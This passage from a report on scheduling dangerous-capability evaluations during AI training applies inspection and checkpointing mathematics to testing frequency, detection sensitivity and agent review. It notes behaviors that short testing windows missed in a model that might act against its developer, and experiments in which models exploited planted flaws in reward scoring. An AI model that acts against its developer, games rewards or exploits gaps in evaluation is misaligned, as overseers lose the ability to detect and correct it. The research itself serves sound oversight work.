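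Outside testers often get less time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect public information about testers' access before release. According to the list, the UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and METR had three weeks with GPT-5.

Faster testing can miss more problems. Before allowing wide use of Claude Mythos Preview in its internal coding tools, Anthropic held the model back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen light assessments. The team looked mainly for signs that the model might act against the company's interests, and it recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviors appeared only during monitored internal use. Anthropic's system card, the document describing its tests of the model, says the team missed them partly because the short window encouraged testers to focus on the most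 blatant failures. It also says that rare behaviors in very long tasks are hard to find without many examples.

During training, a fast test that misses some crossings can be a better choice than a slow, perfect one. In the 90-day example, a one-day test that misses half of crossings at random leads to a total loss of about 34 units on its best schedule, compared with about 75 for a perfect test that takes four weeks. If the fast test misses the same half every time, its total rises to about 59, which is still lower. But these totals count losses only until the end of the run. A test that always misses the same half would leave those crossings hidden when the developer decided whether to release the model, so the slow test would be worth waiting for at that point.

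### A single irreversible harm

A constant loss of 20 units a day suits harm that builds up over time, such as repeated misuse. The theft of a model's weights happens once, and the developer cannot undo it. Suppose such a harm causes a loss of 2,000 units and happens at a random time after the crossing unless an evaluation detects the crossing first.

If the harm takes an average of 100 days to happen, it has about a 1% chance of happening each day. The expected loss is then 20 units a day, as in the original example, and the schedule hardly changes. The table shows what happens if the harm comes sooner.

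| Average time from crossing to harm | Best interval | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 9.5 days | 18 |
| 10 days | 3.3 days | 56 |
| 1 day | 1.5 days | 153 |
| Less than 10 hours | Never evaluate | 200 |

Faster harm calls for more frequent evaluations, up to a point. An evaluation can prevent the harm only if the model crossed recently, so when harm follows the crossing very quickly, an evaluation is almost always too late. If the harm takes m days on average, one evaluation can save at most λ × m × 2,000 units, or 2.34m. When m is below about 0.43 days, or ten hours, this is less than the evaluation costs.

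Turnaround time makes this limit much stricter. If harm follows the crossing by one day on average and results take five days, evaluations could prevent fewer than 1% of harms. The developer would have to put safeguards in place before the crossing, or keep people and software away from each new checkpoint until its results arrived. Anthropic took the second approach during its 24-hour window, when the model had no access to the company's agentic tools.

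Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, thinks harm before release is a real possibility. Axios quotes him as saying that a capable model with bad aims would already do damage during training or internal testing. If he is right, a developer needs protection in place from the start of training.

The opposite case is a model that can do no serious harm until its release. A developer cannot take back published weights, so suppose that an undetected crossing causes a loss of 2,000 units if the model is released and no loss before then. The date of the crossing no longer matters, and all the testing should come at the end.

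If each test then has an independent 50% chance of missing the crossing, the first test reduces the expected loss from 200 units to 100, the second to 50, and so on. The seventh saves 1.6 units and the eighth only 0.8, so the developer should run seven.

METR's proposal for twice-yearly trials makes the same distinction. It applies only where the stakes between trials are not too high and developers can at least partly reverse a release, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model that runs on their own servers. A higher level of risk may then be tolerable for a few months if misuse is unlikely. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also lists the reversibility of deployment among the factors that affect when developers should assess a model.

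### The end of the run

A fixed end date barely changes the spacing. Nine, ten or eleven evenly spaced evaluations all cost between 18.6 and 18.7 units, so the developer can choose whichever number suits its staff.

The last evaluation is different because the model may stay in use long after training ends. Suppose the developer skips the test on day 90 to save one unit. There is about a 1% chance that the model crossed the threshold after the test on day 81. If nobody notices for a year, at 20 units a day, the expected loss is about 70 units. The loss would be higher if release exposed the model to more people and so raised the delay cost. A developer that has to cut one evaluation should cut one from the middle of the run and spread the others out.

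### When more frequent tests do not help

All of these schedules except those with repeated misses assume that an evaluation has a fair chance of revealing a crossing as soon as it happens. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) describe a problem in which detection instead depends on how far the model is past the threshold.

They place dangerous abilities on a single scale, y, and assume tests can be ordered along it by severity. The model's true level at time t is yₜ. It fails every test above that level and may or may not pass those below. The evaluators' estimate is the level of the highest test the model passes, so it can be too low but never too high.

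The test-sensitivity rate, r(y), describes how likely the tests near level y are to register the ability. If r is 2 throughout one unit of the scale, the chance that at least one test in that unit gives a positive result is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. For a danger threshold y*, the probability of having detected a crossing is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du),

with the integral running from y* to yₜ. When r is constant, this becomes 1 − e^(−r(yₜ − y*)). Just after the crossing it is close to zero, because a model barely above the threshold can pass hardly any of the tests beyond it. To reach 95%, the level has to exceed the threshold by about 3/r. That is 1.5 units when r is 2 and 6 units when r is 0.5.

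Testing more often does not reduce this overshoot. Bova and colleagues assume that results persist as long as the tests stay the same, so a test that missed an ability will miss it again. Evaluators learn something new only when the model improves enough to pass harder tests or when they add tests. This is an extreme form of the repeated misses that engineers describe in safety valve testing.

Bova and colleagues simulated a model whose capability rises by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. They compared a high sensitivity with a low one a quarter as large. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. They then repeated the comparison with sensitivity falling to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The table gives the average lag for crossings that the tests eventually detected.

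| Tests | High sensitivity: average lag | High sensitivity: never detected | Low sensitivity: average lag | Low sensitivity: never detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive at every level | 0.5 steps | Almost none | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Weak above level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% | 1.27 steps | About 40% |

The lag with low sensitivity falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when the harder tests are weak, but only because the crossings that would have been detected late are now never detected. An evaluator who looked only at known crossings, or a developer that estimated detection delays from its own records, would wrongly conclude that detection had improved.

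Where the strong tests are placed also matters. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold above the point where sensitivity drops, the tests missed more than 80% of crossings in both cases. When they instead made the tests weak below level 6 and strong above it, the strong tests eventually detected most crossings, but about one step later than before. The estimated danger level was also far too low as the model approached the threshold, so its developer would have had little warning. If there are no tests just above the threshold, the chance of detection stays at zero until the model reaches the next group of tests.

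In the 90-day run, the overshoot adds to the delay just as turnaround time does. Suppose the danger level rises by one unit every ten days and keeps rising after the crossing. The average overshoot is 1/r, so a sensitivity of 0.5 adds 20 days to the delay and a sensitivity of 1 adds ten. Doubling the sensitivity would therefore save 0.1 × 10 × 20 = 20 units of cost, which is more than the whole cost of the original ten-evaluation schedule. If the crossing comes near the end of the run, training might finish before the overshoot is large enough for the developer to detect it.

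### How to divide spending between tests

Evaluators cannot make every test highly sensitive, so Bova and colleagues considered where to spend a limited budget. If evaluators knew how quickly the danger level was rising, they could spend the whole budget on tests at and just below the next level. In practice they have to predict the rise from past estimates, which are already too low. Tests that stay close to the estimated level therefore fall further behind the actual level over time, and a sudden acceleration makes the error worse.

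If evaluators instead spend the whole budget on tests at the danger threshold, they may not see the model approaching it, which leaves less time to prepare a response. They may even cut spending on testing because no results have been positive. And if they have set the threshold too high, harm can begin before any of their tests would detect it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing each period's budget between tests near the current estimate and tests of more severe dangers. They also warn against starting late, because evaluators then have to spend more in less time and know less about the trend.

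Competition between developers could undermine this. In one simulation, spending on new tests starts high and then falls quickly as commercial pressure grows. For a while, the early tests make the estimate of the danger level more accurate. Then the model moves beyond what those tests can measure, the error jumps just past the threshold, and the chance of ever detecting the crossing becomes very low. The developer could not have predicted this from the tests' good early results.

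The paper also sketches six situations that a cautious government might face. If danger is rising slowly and is still far from the threshold, it suggests building new tests near the threshold and recording in advance what results to expect if the current estimates are right. If new tests suddenly show faster growth, it recommends more extensive testing and follow-up. If past models turned out to be more dangerous than they seemed at release and much stronger ones are about to arrive, it suggests requiring developers to scale up in smaller steps to allow more time for testing.

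Bova and colleagues' model contains no price per test and no delay cost, so it cannot produce a schedule. It also assumes there are no false alarms and treats danger as a single quantity, although the worst risks may come from combinations of abilities. Its simulation numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that real sensitivity rates are hard to infer from such results.

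A developer with saved checkpoints could roughly estimate r by using its best later tests to date each crossing, then measuring how much further the ability rose before the original tests detected it. If sensitivity is constant, the average rise is about 1/r. The estimate would be too favorable if the later tests also missed some crossings.

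## Experiments: how abilities appear from one checkpoint to the next

The schedules for the 90-day run rest on an assumed hazard. Open models offer some evidence about the real one, because their developers publish checkpoints and researchers can test the same model at dozens of points in its training. The studies below measure harmless skills, from copying a string of text to repairing software, so applying their results to dangerous abilities assumes that those abilities develop in the same way.

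### Gains within a stage and between stages

Over most of pretraining, scores on broad benchmarks rise slowly. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports tests of 54 checkpoints from one pretraining run, taken between 0.04 trillion and 4.19 trillion tokens. Over the last 1.7 trillion tokens, about 40% of the run, scores rose by 2.6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and by 2.0 points on a set of school mathematics problems. Changes this small are hard to see from one checkpoint to the next, since on the shortest tests a single answer changed the score by two points.

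New training stages bring larger changes. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores for the open Olmo 2 models on a benchmark of how-to procedures. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.1 to 10.4 over eight pretraining checkpoints, then reached 22.3 after midtraining and 27.4 after post-training. For the 1-billion-parameter model, midtraining raised the score from 1.6 to 6.4. Part of such a gain may come from the smaller weight updates that developers use towards the end of a stage, which added 6.8 points in one run described in *Singularity-Bench* (2026).

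In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine checkpoints from five pretraining stages of a 30-billion-parameter model on 500 software repair tasks, with eight attempts at each. At the end of the second stage, 10.2% of attempts succeeded. The third stage added records of agents at work to the training data, and the success rate rose to 23.0% two thirds of the way through the stage and 27.3% by its end. The last two stages together added only 3.4 points. The third stage also trained the model on longer texts, so the new data may not explain the whole gain. Conventional benchmarks were a poor guide to this gain. Over the last third of the third stage, their combined score rose by 0.09 points, while the success rate on software repair rose by 4.35 points.

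These results suggest that the hazard goes up when a stage with new kinds of data begins, but they don't show that crossings happen on the first day of the stage. If the threshold had been a 25% success rate, Qin and colleagues' model would have crossed it in the last third of the third stage, and an evaluation at the start of that stage would have been too early to detect the crossing. The 90-day example placed extra evaluations just after each change of stage because it assumed that the crossing came then. A developer that expects abilities to appear more slowly should spread its evaluations through the new stage.

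Checkpoints from pretraining are also awkward to test, because the model continues text and does not yet reliably follow instructions. Qin and colleagues gave each model the beginning of another agent's work record and let it continue. On a sample of 100 tasks, one model succeeded in 4% of attempts when the record used a rigid data format and 33% when it combined plain headings with tags. Evaluators who used the rigid format would have underestimated that model at every checkpoint, no matter how many they tested.

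### Reinforcement learning

Changes during reinforcement learning can be much sharper. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles in a programming language they had invented. Before training, the model solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. They first rewarded partly correct programs, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%. If a developer had evaluated the model every 100 steps, it would have solved almost no puzzles in four evaluations in a row, then most of them in one of the next.

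The jump came earlier when Sun and colleagues saved and reused successful attempts, but it never came on a harder family of puzzles. They had chosen problems the model could not solve, which probably makes abrupt gains more common in their results than in ordinary training. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports more mixed results, with models mastering some training examples early, learning some hard ones smoothly, and never improving on others even though they were sometimes rewarded for a correct answer.

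Timing also varies between similar runs. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran eight reinforcement learning experiments on one small model, each with a flaw planted in the scoring. The model began to exploit the flaw between steps 68 and 478 in six experiments and never did in the other two.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, argues that tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model if an ability can appear after a little extra training. The same limit applies to every kind of inspection, because a clean result describes only the system's state at the time of the test. Abrupt gains are most harmful to condition-based schedules, which need a warning sign before an ability crosses the threshold.

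### How much of the abruptness comes from the scoring

The debate about sudden abilities began with comparisons between models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues (2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady progress look sudden.

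Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its accuracy on each step rises steadily from 50% to 95% over a 90-day run. If the steps succeed or fail independently, its chance of completing the task is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Day | Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 40 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 60 | 80% | 10.7% |
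| 80 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 90 | 95% | 59.9% |

By day 40, accuracy per step has risen 20 points. But if the developer tries the whole task 20 times that day, there is a 56% chance that every attempt fails. The success rate on the whole task doesn't pass 50% until about day 87.

If the danger depends on completing the whole task, the jump in the success rate reflects a real jump in danger, which matters for an inspection schedule. An intruder who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network is still outside it. Scoring each step separately would give an earlier warning, but the harm would still begin late in the training run.

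In this example, the crossing date also depends heavily on how the threshold is defined. Suppose a user can tell when a step has failed and have the model retry it once. At 70% accuracy per step, the chance of completing the task rises from 2.8% to 39%. The chance passes 50% on day 48 instead of day 87. A threshold defined for a model working alone would therefore be reached more than five weeks too late if the model has a competent helper.

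Later work found jumps that remain under a gentler scoring rule. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the open Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size has ten training runs, with 154 checkpoints per run. The four tasks were simple, such as repeating a string or continuing a numbered list. Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability the model gave to the correct next token, which can take any value from 0 to 1. This probability typically stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

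They traced the leap to attention patterns, which determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. Copying a few of these patterns from the checkpoint after the leap into the one before it recovered most of the improvement, so the leap reflected a change inside the model. Different examples of the same task became solvable at different times, so an average over many examples would rise more gradually than the score on any one of them. This helps explain why benchmark curves can be smooth even when learning is abrupt.

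In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that such a jump appears in less capable models after they are fine-tuned, or trained briefly, on the task. Using only small models, they could in some cases predict accurately whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. A developer could likewise fine-tune a copy of a checkpoint before evaluating it, which might reveal an ability that has not yet appeared in the training run.

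### Abilities that come and go

An ability can also disappear and then return. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo 3 and another open model. In one test, the worked examples in the prompt have the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the model must then calculate 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of 8. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. At the speed its developers reported, 1,000 processors would take about three hours to train the model from one of these checkpoints to the next.

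These swings also appeared in the probabilities the model gave to right and wrong answers, so the scoring rule does not explain them. Scores on ten common datasets were stable throughout. In most of the unstable tests, a tempting shortcut conflicts with the correct method, and Wen and colleagues think the two compete for limited space in the model. Larger models showed the same behavior on harder tasks.

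Differences between checkpoints can persist after pretraining. Wen and colleagues gave two checkpoints the same extra training in mathematics and then tested them on difficult science questions. The checkpoint saved after 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3%, while the one saved after 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%.

An evaluation can miss an ability that a model has temporarily lost. Repeating the test on the same checkpoint would probably give the same result, because one more training step hardly changed the model's answers. A checkpoint from a few hours earlier or later might give a different result. A developer who can run an evaluation twice may therefore learn more by testing two neighboring checkpoints than by testing one checkpoint twice.

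### Differences between otherwise identical runs

A random seed is a number that determines the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the seed affects the outcome. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned a general method and those that had not. The share of successful runs generally grew gradually with model size. But someone who trained only one model of each size could have seen either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seed.

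Zhao and colleagues then took a language model with half a billion parameters, replaced part of its final layers with random values and retrained it 80 times. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, some copies scored almost zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. The others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All copies of a model three times as large scored roughly 25% or better. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score. Training loss did not form two clusters, so a developer could not have told from the loss alone which kind of run it had.

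If runs differ in this way, the result of one earlier run is weak evidence about the next, even with an unchanged recipe. The differences also affect how the average hazard changes over time. Suppose half of all runs gain an ability at a constant hazard of 0.05 a day and the other half never gain it. At the start, the average hazard is 0.025 a day. After 40 days of accurate evaluations that do not find the ability, the run will probably never gain it, and the average hazard is down to 0.006 a day. By the square-root rule, the interval between evaluations should be twice as long as at the start, although the hazard has not fallen in any individual run.

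However, developers rarely reuse a training recipe unchanged. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, larger models acquired abilities earlier on average and in more of the runs. When the task was to repeat a string, all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, while some runs of the smaller models never did. A developer that predicts the next crossing date from its previous, smaller model will therefore tend to predict one that is too late.

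The order in which abilities appear seems to carry over from one model to another better than the timing does. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks. They used about 20 checkpoints per model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training, and recorded when each task first passed a fixed accuracy. The correlation between the orders in two models averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order, and was never below 0.64. The correlation dropped substantially when they replaced the fixed accuracy with a share of each model's own best score.

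Tasks that combined simpler skills usually emerged no earlier than the skills themselves (54 of 76 cases). In 19 cases the combined task emerged before one of its components, and in three it emerged before both. Liu and colleagues suggest using this order to monitor whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. A developer that knew which harmless skills had preceded a dangerous one in earlier models could evaluate a new model more often once those skills appeared, though the dangerous skill could still appear first.

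### What a few crossings reveal about the hazard

A frontier developer has only a few dissimilar training runs from which to estimate a hazard. When an evaluation shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer learns only that the model crossed it sometime after the previous evaluation.

The likelihood of an observation is its probability for a given value of the hazard. A crossing found at tₖ but not at tₖ₋₁ has likelihood F(tₖ) − F(tₖ₋₁), and a run that ends at time t without a crossing has likelihood 1 − F(t). Suppose a developer has completed three 90-day runs. One evaluation in the first run was clean on day 54 and the next found a crossing on day 63. The other two runs had no crossing. If all three share a constant hazard λ, the likelihood of the whole record is

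L(λ) = (e^(−54λ) − e^(−63λ)) × e^(−90λ) × e^(−90λ).

The likelihood is highest when λ is 0.0042 a day, which gives a 31% chance of a crossing in the next 90-day run. But the standard 95% confidence limits for a single event range from 0.00011 to 0.023 a day, which correspond to chances of 1% and 88%. If a day of delay costs as much as 20 evaluations, the best interval between evaluations could be from 2.1 to 31 days.

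More crossings narrow the range slowly.

| Crossings observed | Range of λ, as a multiple of the estimate | Longest plausible best interval divided by the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1.3 |

INEL's estimate for emergency diesel generators drew on 50 failures. No developer is likely to have 50 comparable crossings.

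The square root reduces the effect of errors in the hazard estimate. With one observed crossing, the developer's best guess is to evaluate every 4.9 days. That schedule costs about 40% more than the best one if the true hazard is at the top of the range, and about three times as much if it is at the bottom, where almost all of the cost is for unnecessary evaluations.

A record without any crossings is even less informative. After four 90-day runs without a crossing, the 95% upper limit on λ still allows a 53% chance of one in the fifth. The data set no lower limit above zero, so they cannot show on their own that evaluations are worth their cost.

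If the developer tests a run only at the end, on day 90, and finds a crossing, the likelihood is 1 − e^(−90λ), which keeps increasing as λ grows. The result rules out very low hazards but sets no upper limit, because the crossing could have happened in the first hour.

All these ranges assume that the runs share one hazard. The variation with seed and model size means they probably don't, so the real uncertainty is wider.

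### Testing old checkpoints

After finding a crossing, a developer can test saved checkpoints to work out when it happened. If an ability never disappears once gained, a binary search does this quickly. With 100 checkpoints, the developer tests the 50th first, then the 25th if the ability is there or the 75th if it isn't. Each test halves the remaining range, so seven tests are enough. Baherwani and colleagues searched their 154 checkpoints this way. One pass through PaperBench costs $9,500, so seven tests would cost $66,500, while testing all 100 checkpoints would cost $950,000. If regular evaluations have narrowed the crossing to ten checkpoints, four more tests will find it.

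Baherwani and colleagues checked that abilities did not disappear in their models, but Wen and colleagues' results show that abilities can disappear. Suppose a model has an ability from checkpoint 30 onwards, except for a brief loss at checkpoint 50. A search that starts at checkpoint 50 would miss the ability, discard the first half of the run and date the crossing to checkpoint 51, when the ability returned. The developer would then underestimate how long the model had the ability. Testing several checkpoints from before the apparent crossing would reduce this risk.

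Inaccurate tests cause the same kind of error. If each test has a 10% chance of missing an ability that is present, at least one of the seven will miss it in about 30% of searches, making the search date the crossing too late. Repeating every negative test once reduces this to about 3% if the misses are independent. An ability that shows only after post-training is harder to date, because the developer has to give each old checkpoint some of that training first. Qin and colleagues point out that this adds cost and changes the model under evaluation.

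Knowing the crossing date more exactly barely improves the estimate of a constant hazard. In the three-run example, learning that the crossing came on day 58 would leave λ at 0.0042, because the uncertainty comes from having only one crossing. The exact date is more useful for learning how the hazard changes during a run. If the crossing is known only to fall between day 54 and day 63, the model might have crossed the threshold just before a change of stage on day 60 or just after it, and those two cases call for different schedules in the next run. For a run tested only at the end, a search also gives the missing upper limit on λ.

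A developer can also get more observations by testing old checkpoints from several runs to find when many related skills appeared, including some that nobody thought to test at the time. Skills in the same run tend to develop together, so ten of them provide less information than ten independent crossings, but they would show whether gains cluster in particular stages of training.

If an evaluation on day 90 finds a dangerous ability and a search dates it to day 44, the developer knows which weeks of use and access to review. The search does not shorten the delay. Staff have already handled the model under the wrong precautions for 46 days, and anyone who stole a copy in that time still has it.

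## Field studies: inspection formulas used on training clusters and deployed agents

A developer with only one or two recorded threshold crossings has too little data to test an evaluation schedule. But the same mathematics applies to saving a model during training in case the hardware fails, and to reviewing deployed agents, and both of these problems have much better records.

### Saving a model in case the hardware fails

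Large training runs use hundreds or thousands of processors in sync, so one broken processor can stop them all. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the AI cluster software company Lablup, cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model. After each failure, the developer restarts from the last saved checkpoint and repeats the work done since. More frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work, but each one briefly pauses training.

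Let δ be the time a save takes, T the interval between saves and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a share δ/T of the time. A failure happens on average halfway between two saves and wastes T/2, so with one failure every M hours the wasted share is T/(2M). The sum of the two shares is lowest when they are equal, at

T = √(2δM).

Young published this formula in 1974 and Daly later refined it, so engineers call it the Young/Daly rule. It is the square-root rule with δ as the inspection cost, 1/M as the hazard and a delay cost of 1, since an hour of lost work takes an hour of training to redo. Lost time is measured from the last save to the failure, and detection delay from the failure to the next inspection, but both average half an interval.

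Lablup applied the rule to 55 days of records from a cluster of 504 processors that was training a language model with 102 billion parameters. Each training stage used longer texts than the one before. In 1,294 hours of training, 23 runs ended abnormally, which gives M = 56.2 hours.

| Text length, in tokens | Save time | Actual interval | Best interval | Total cost, share of time | Cost at best interval |
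|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 18 seconds | 133.5 minutes | 44.9 minutes | 2.20% | 1.33% |
| 32,000 | 31.7 seconds | 199 minutes | 59.7 minutes | 3.22% | 1.77% |
| 100,000 | 30 seconds | 81.5 minutes | 58.1 minutes | 1.82% | 1.72% |

In the first two stages, the interval was about three times the optimum, and the overhead was 65% and 82% above the minimum. In the last stage, the interval was 40% too long, and the overhead was only 6% above the minimum. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives a longer formula that also includes recovery time. With the cluster's average loading time of 33 minutes as the recovery time, this formula raises the optimal interval for the last stage from 58.1 to 58.9 minutes.

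The figures in the table are calculated, but Lablup also measured how much work each of the 23 failures wasted. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) treats the average loss as half the interval between saves, whatever the distribution of failures. Half an interval in the first stage, which accounted for 466 of the 523 saves, is 1.11 hours, close to the measured average loss of 0.98 hours. Individual losses varied. Operators sometimes stopped a run just after a save and lost only a few minutes, while some unexpected failures wasted two to three hours.

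The recovery method affected lost time more than the interval did. Using the best interval in the first stage would have saved about half an hour per failure, while median downtime was 1.4 hours shorter when software restarted training automatically (1.9 hours) than when staff restarted it by hand (3.3 hours). However, only four recoveries were automatic, and they may have followed simpler faults. Downtime, like turnaround time, does not affect the best interval.

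The same kind of calculation was used in training Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, with a checkpoint saved every 48 minutes. Save time was also cut from 269 seconds to 30. With 30-second saves, a 48-minute interval is best if failures happen about every 38 hours. At the same failure rate, the best interval with the slower saves would have been 2.4 hours.

The rule is useful here because operators can measure everything in it. They time hundreds of saves, and they notice each hardware failure because training stops. If the hazard is constant, then with 23 failures the best first-stage interval lies between 37 and 56 minutes with 95% confidence. In the earlier example with a single threshold crossing, the range was 2.1 to 31 days. Saves and failures both use up training time, so operators can compare them without assigning a separate value to delay. A developer looking for a dangerous ability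 has to estimate the severity of harm that has not happened yet, and may see at most one crossing per run.

### Errors that nobody notices

Some hardware faults do not stop a training run. A fault in a processor's memory can change a number without warning, and training continues from the corrupted value. Engineers call this a silent error. It resembles a threshold crossing more than a crash does, because the operator finds both only by checking.

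In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), Aupy, Benoit and colleagues first considered errors that surface on their own after a random delay. An earlier paper had concluded that slower detection calls for longer intervals between checkpoints. Aupy and colleagues proved that the delay does not change the best interval if the operator keeps every checkpoint.

An operator with limited storage may keep only the last three checkpoints. If an error is detected too late, all three may contain it, and the work has to restart from the beginning. In one example, a machine fails every 8.76 hours on average, a save takes ten minutes, and the best interval between saves is about 100 minutes. Over ten days of work, the chance of losing every good copy is about 1 in 2,600. If a save takes only one minute, the best interval falls below 35 minutes, so three copies cover much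 less time and the chance rises to about one half. To reduce it to 1 in 10,000, the operator would have to wait 111 minutes between saves, which would raise the share of machine time wasted from less than 10% to 15%.

Saxena and colleagues similarly found that when detection is very slow, the best interval is at least as long as the detection delay. A developer that wants to date a threshold crossing, or return to a model from before it, likewise needs stored checkpoints that go back further than the longest likely detection delay.

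The formula itself changes when errors come to light only through a check. Suppose the operator checks the results and saves them every T hours, and the two steps together take a time c. An error anywhere in the interval means repeating the whole interval, because the last copy known to be good is the one at its start. Each error therefore wastes T instead of T/2. The share of time lost is c/T + T/M, which is lowest at

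T = √(cM).

The factor of 2 has disappeared, as it did in Munford's model of a factory that discards everything made since the last successful inspection.

Aupy and colleagues recommend several checks per save when checks are much faster than saves, and several saves per check when they are much slower. If a save takes six seconds and a check takes 100, checking every third save is best. In capability evaluation, a save takes seconds and an evaluation may take days, so a developer should save far more checkpoints than it evaluates.

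### Checking an agent's work step by step

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, applied the silent-error form to AI agents. An agent works through n steps and makes a mistake at each with probability ε. Every k steps, a perfect checker examines the result at a cost of c steps. If the checker finds a mistake, the agent repeats the whole segment. A segment is free of mistakes with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so the expected cost is

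(n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k).

When mistakes are rare and checks are not too expensive, this is lowest at about k = √(c/ε), again without the factor of 2.

One test of the formula used GPT-6 Astra on 16-step chains of arithmetic. The model's error rate, measured on separate problems, was 4.9% per step. With each check counted as equivalent to 1, 4 and 16 steps, the formula correctly predicted that the best of the tested intervals would be 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively. For checks every four steps, each counted as one step, the predicted total was 24.4 and the measured total was 24.2.

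This strongly supports the rule's arithmetic under favorable conditions. The checker was a program that could calculate the right answer, and Zhao and colleagues could estimate the error rate from many similar steps. They also found that errors were much more common at some points in a chain than at others, so the single rate was only a summary.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents. When a result was wrong, most went back through the history to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited for it to redo the later steps. Zhou and colleagues timed each part and used dynamic programming to choose the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

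A study with 48 participants then compared this schedule with a single check at the end. Each participant used both methods in three simulated tasks: shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

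Every task in this comparison contained a planted mistake. At the accuracies Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of tasks would contain no mistakes, and extra checks on those would only take time. The average saving in ordinary use would therefore probably be smaller.

Checking more often also made each check 38% quicker, because participants had fewer steps to review. The square-root rule assumes that a check takes the same time at any interval. If that time were proportional to the number of steps covered, checking after every step would be best. Capability evaluations don't get quicker when they are run more often, because the evaluator has to run the same tests however recent the last evaluation was.

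### Reviewing an agent in use

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one batch every two weeks. They checked nine aspects of each interview, including interruptions, delays and sound quality, and the scores formed a reliability index.

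The agent's reliability can rise or fall without a single moment of failure, for example when the firm changes a setting or the supplier updates the underlying model. Zhang and Esposito represent the unpredictable part of this movement as a random drift with variance q per week. After s weeks without a review, the variance of the firm's estimate has grown by qs, so over an interval of h weeks the growth averages qh/2. If each unit of variance costs the firm κ a week through worse decisions, and reviewing a batch costs c, the weekly cost that depends on the interval is

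c/h + κqh/2.

It is lowest at h* = √(2c/(κq)), where the drift rate takes the place of the hazard. This simple form applies when each batch is large enough that its sampling error is small compared with the drift between batches.

The approach comes from the economic design of control charts, which Duncan developed in 1956 for factories. A worker measures a few items at regular intervals, plots their average on a chart, and looks for a fault if the average falls outside set limits. Duncan showed how to choose the number of items, the interval and the limits together on economic grounds. Each sample is an inspection that can miss a fault or raise a false alarm. In Duncan's model the process runs normally until it suddenly shifts, whereas Zhang and Esposito's agent drifts continuously.

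They estimated that the index moved by about 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week, excluding changes that coincided with new releases of the agent's software. Without further reviews, the firm's uncertainty about the index would reach 0.18 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.25 after eight. After about five weeks it would pass 0.20, the size of the largest change seen around any release, and the firm could no longer tell whether a change that large had happened.

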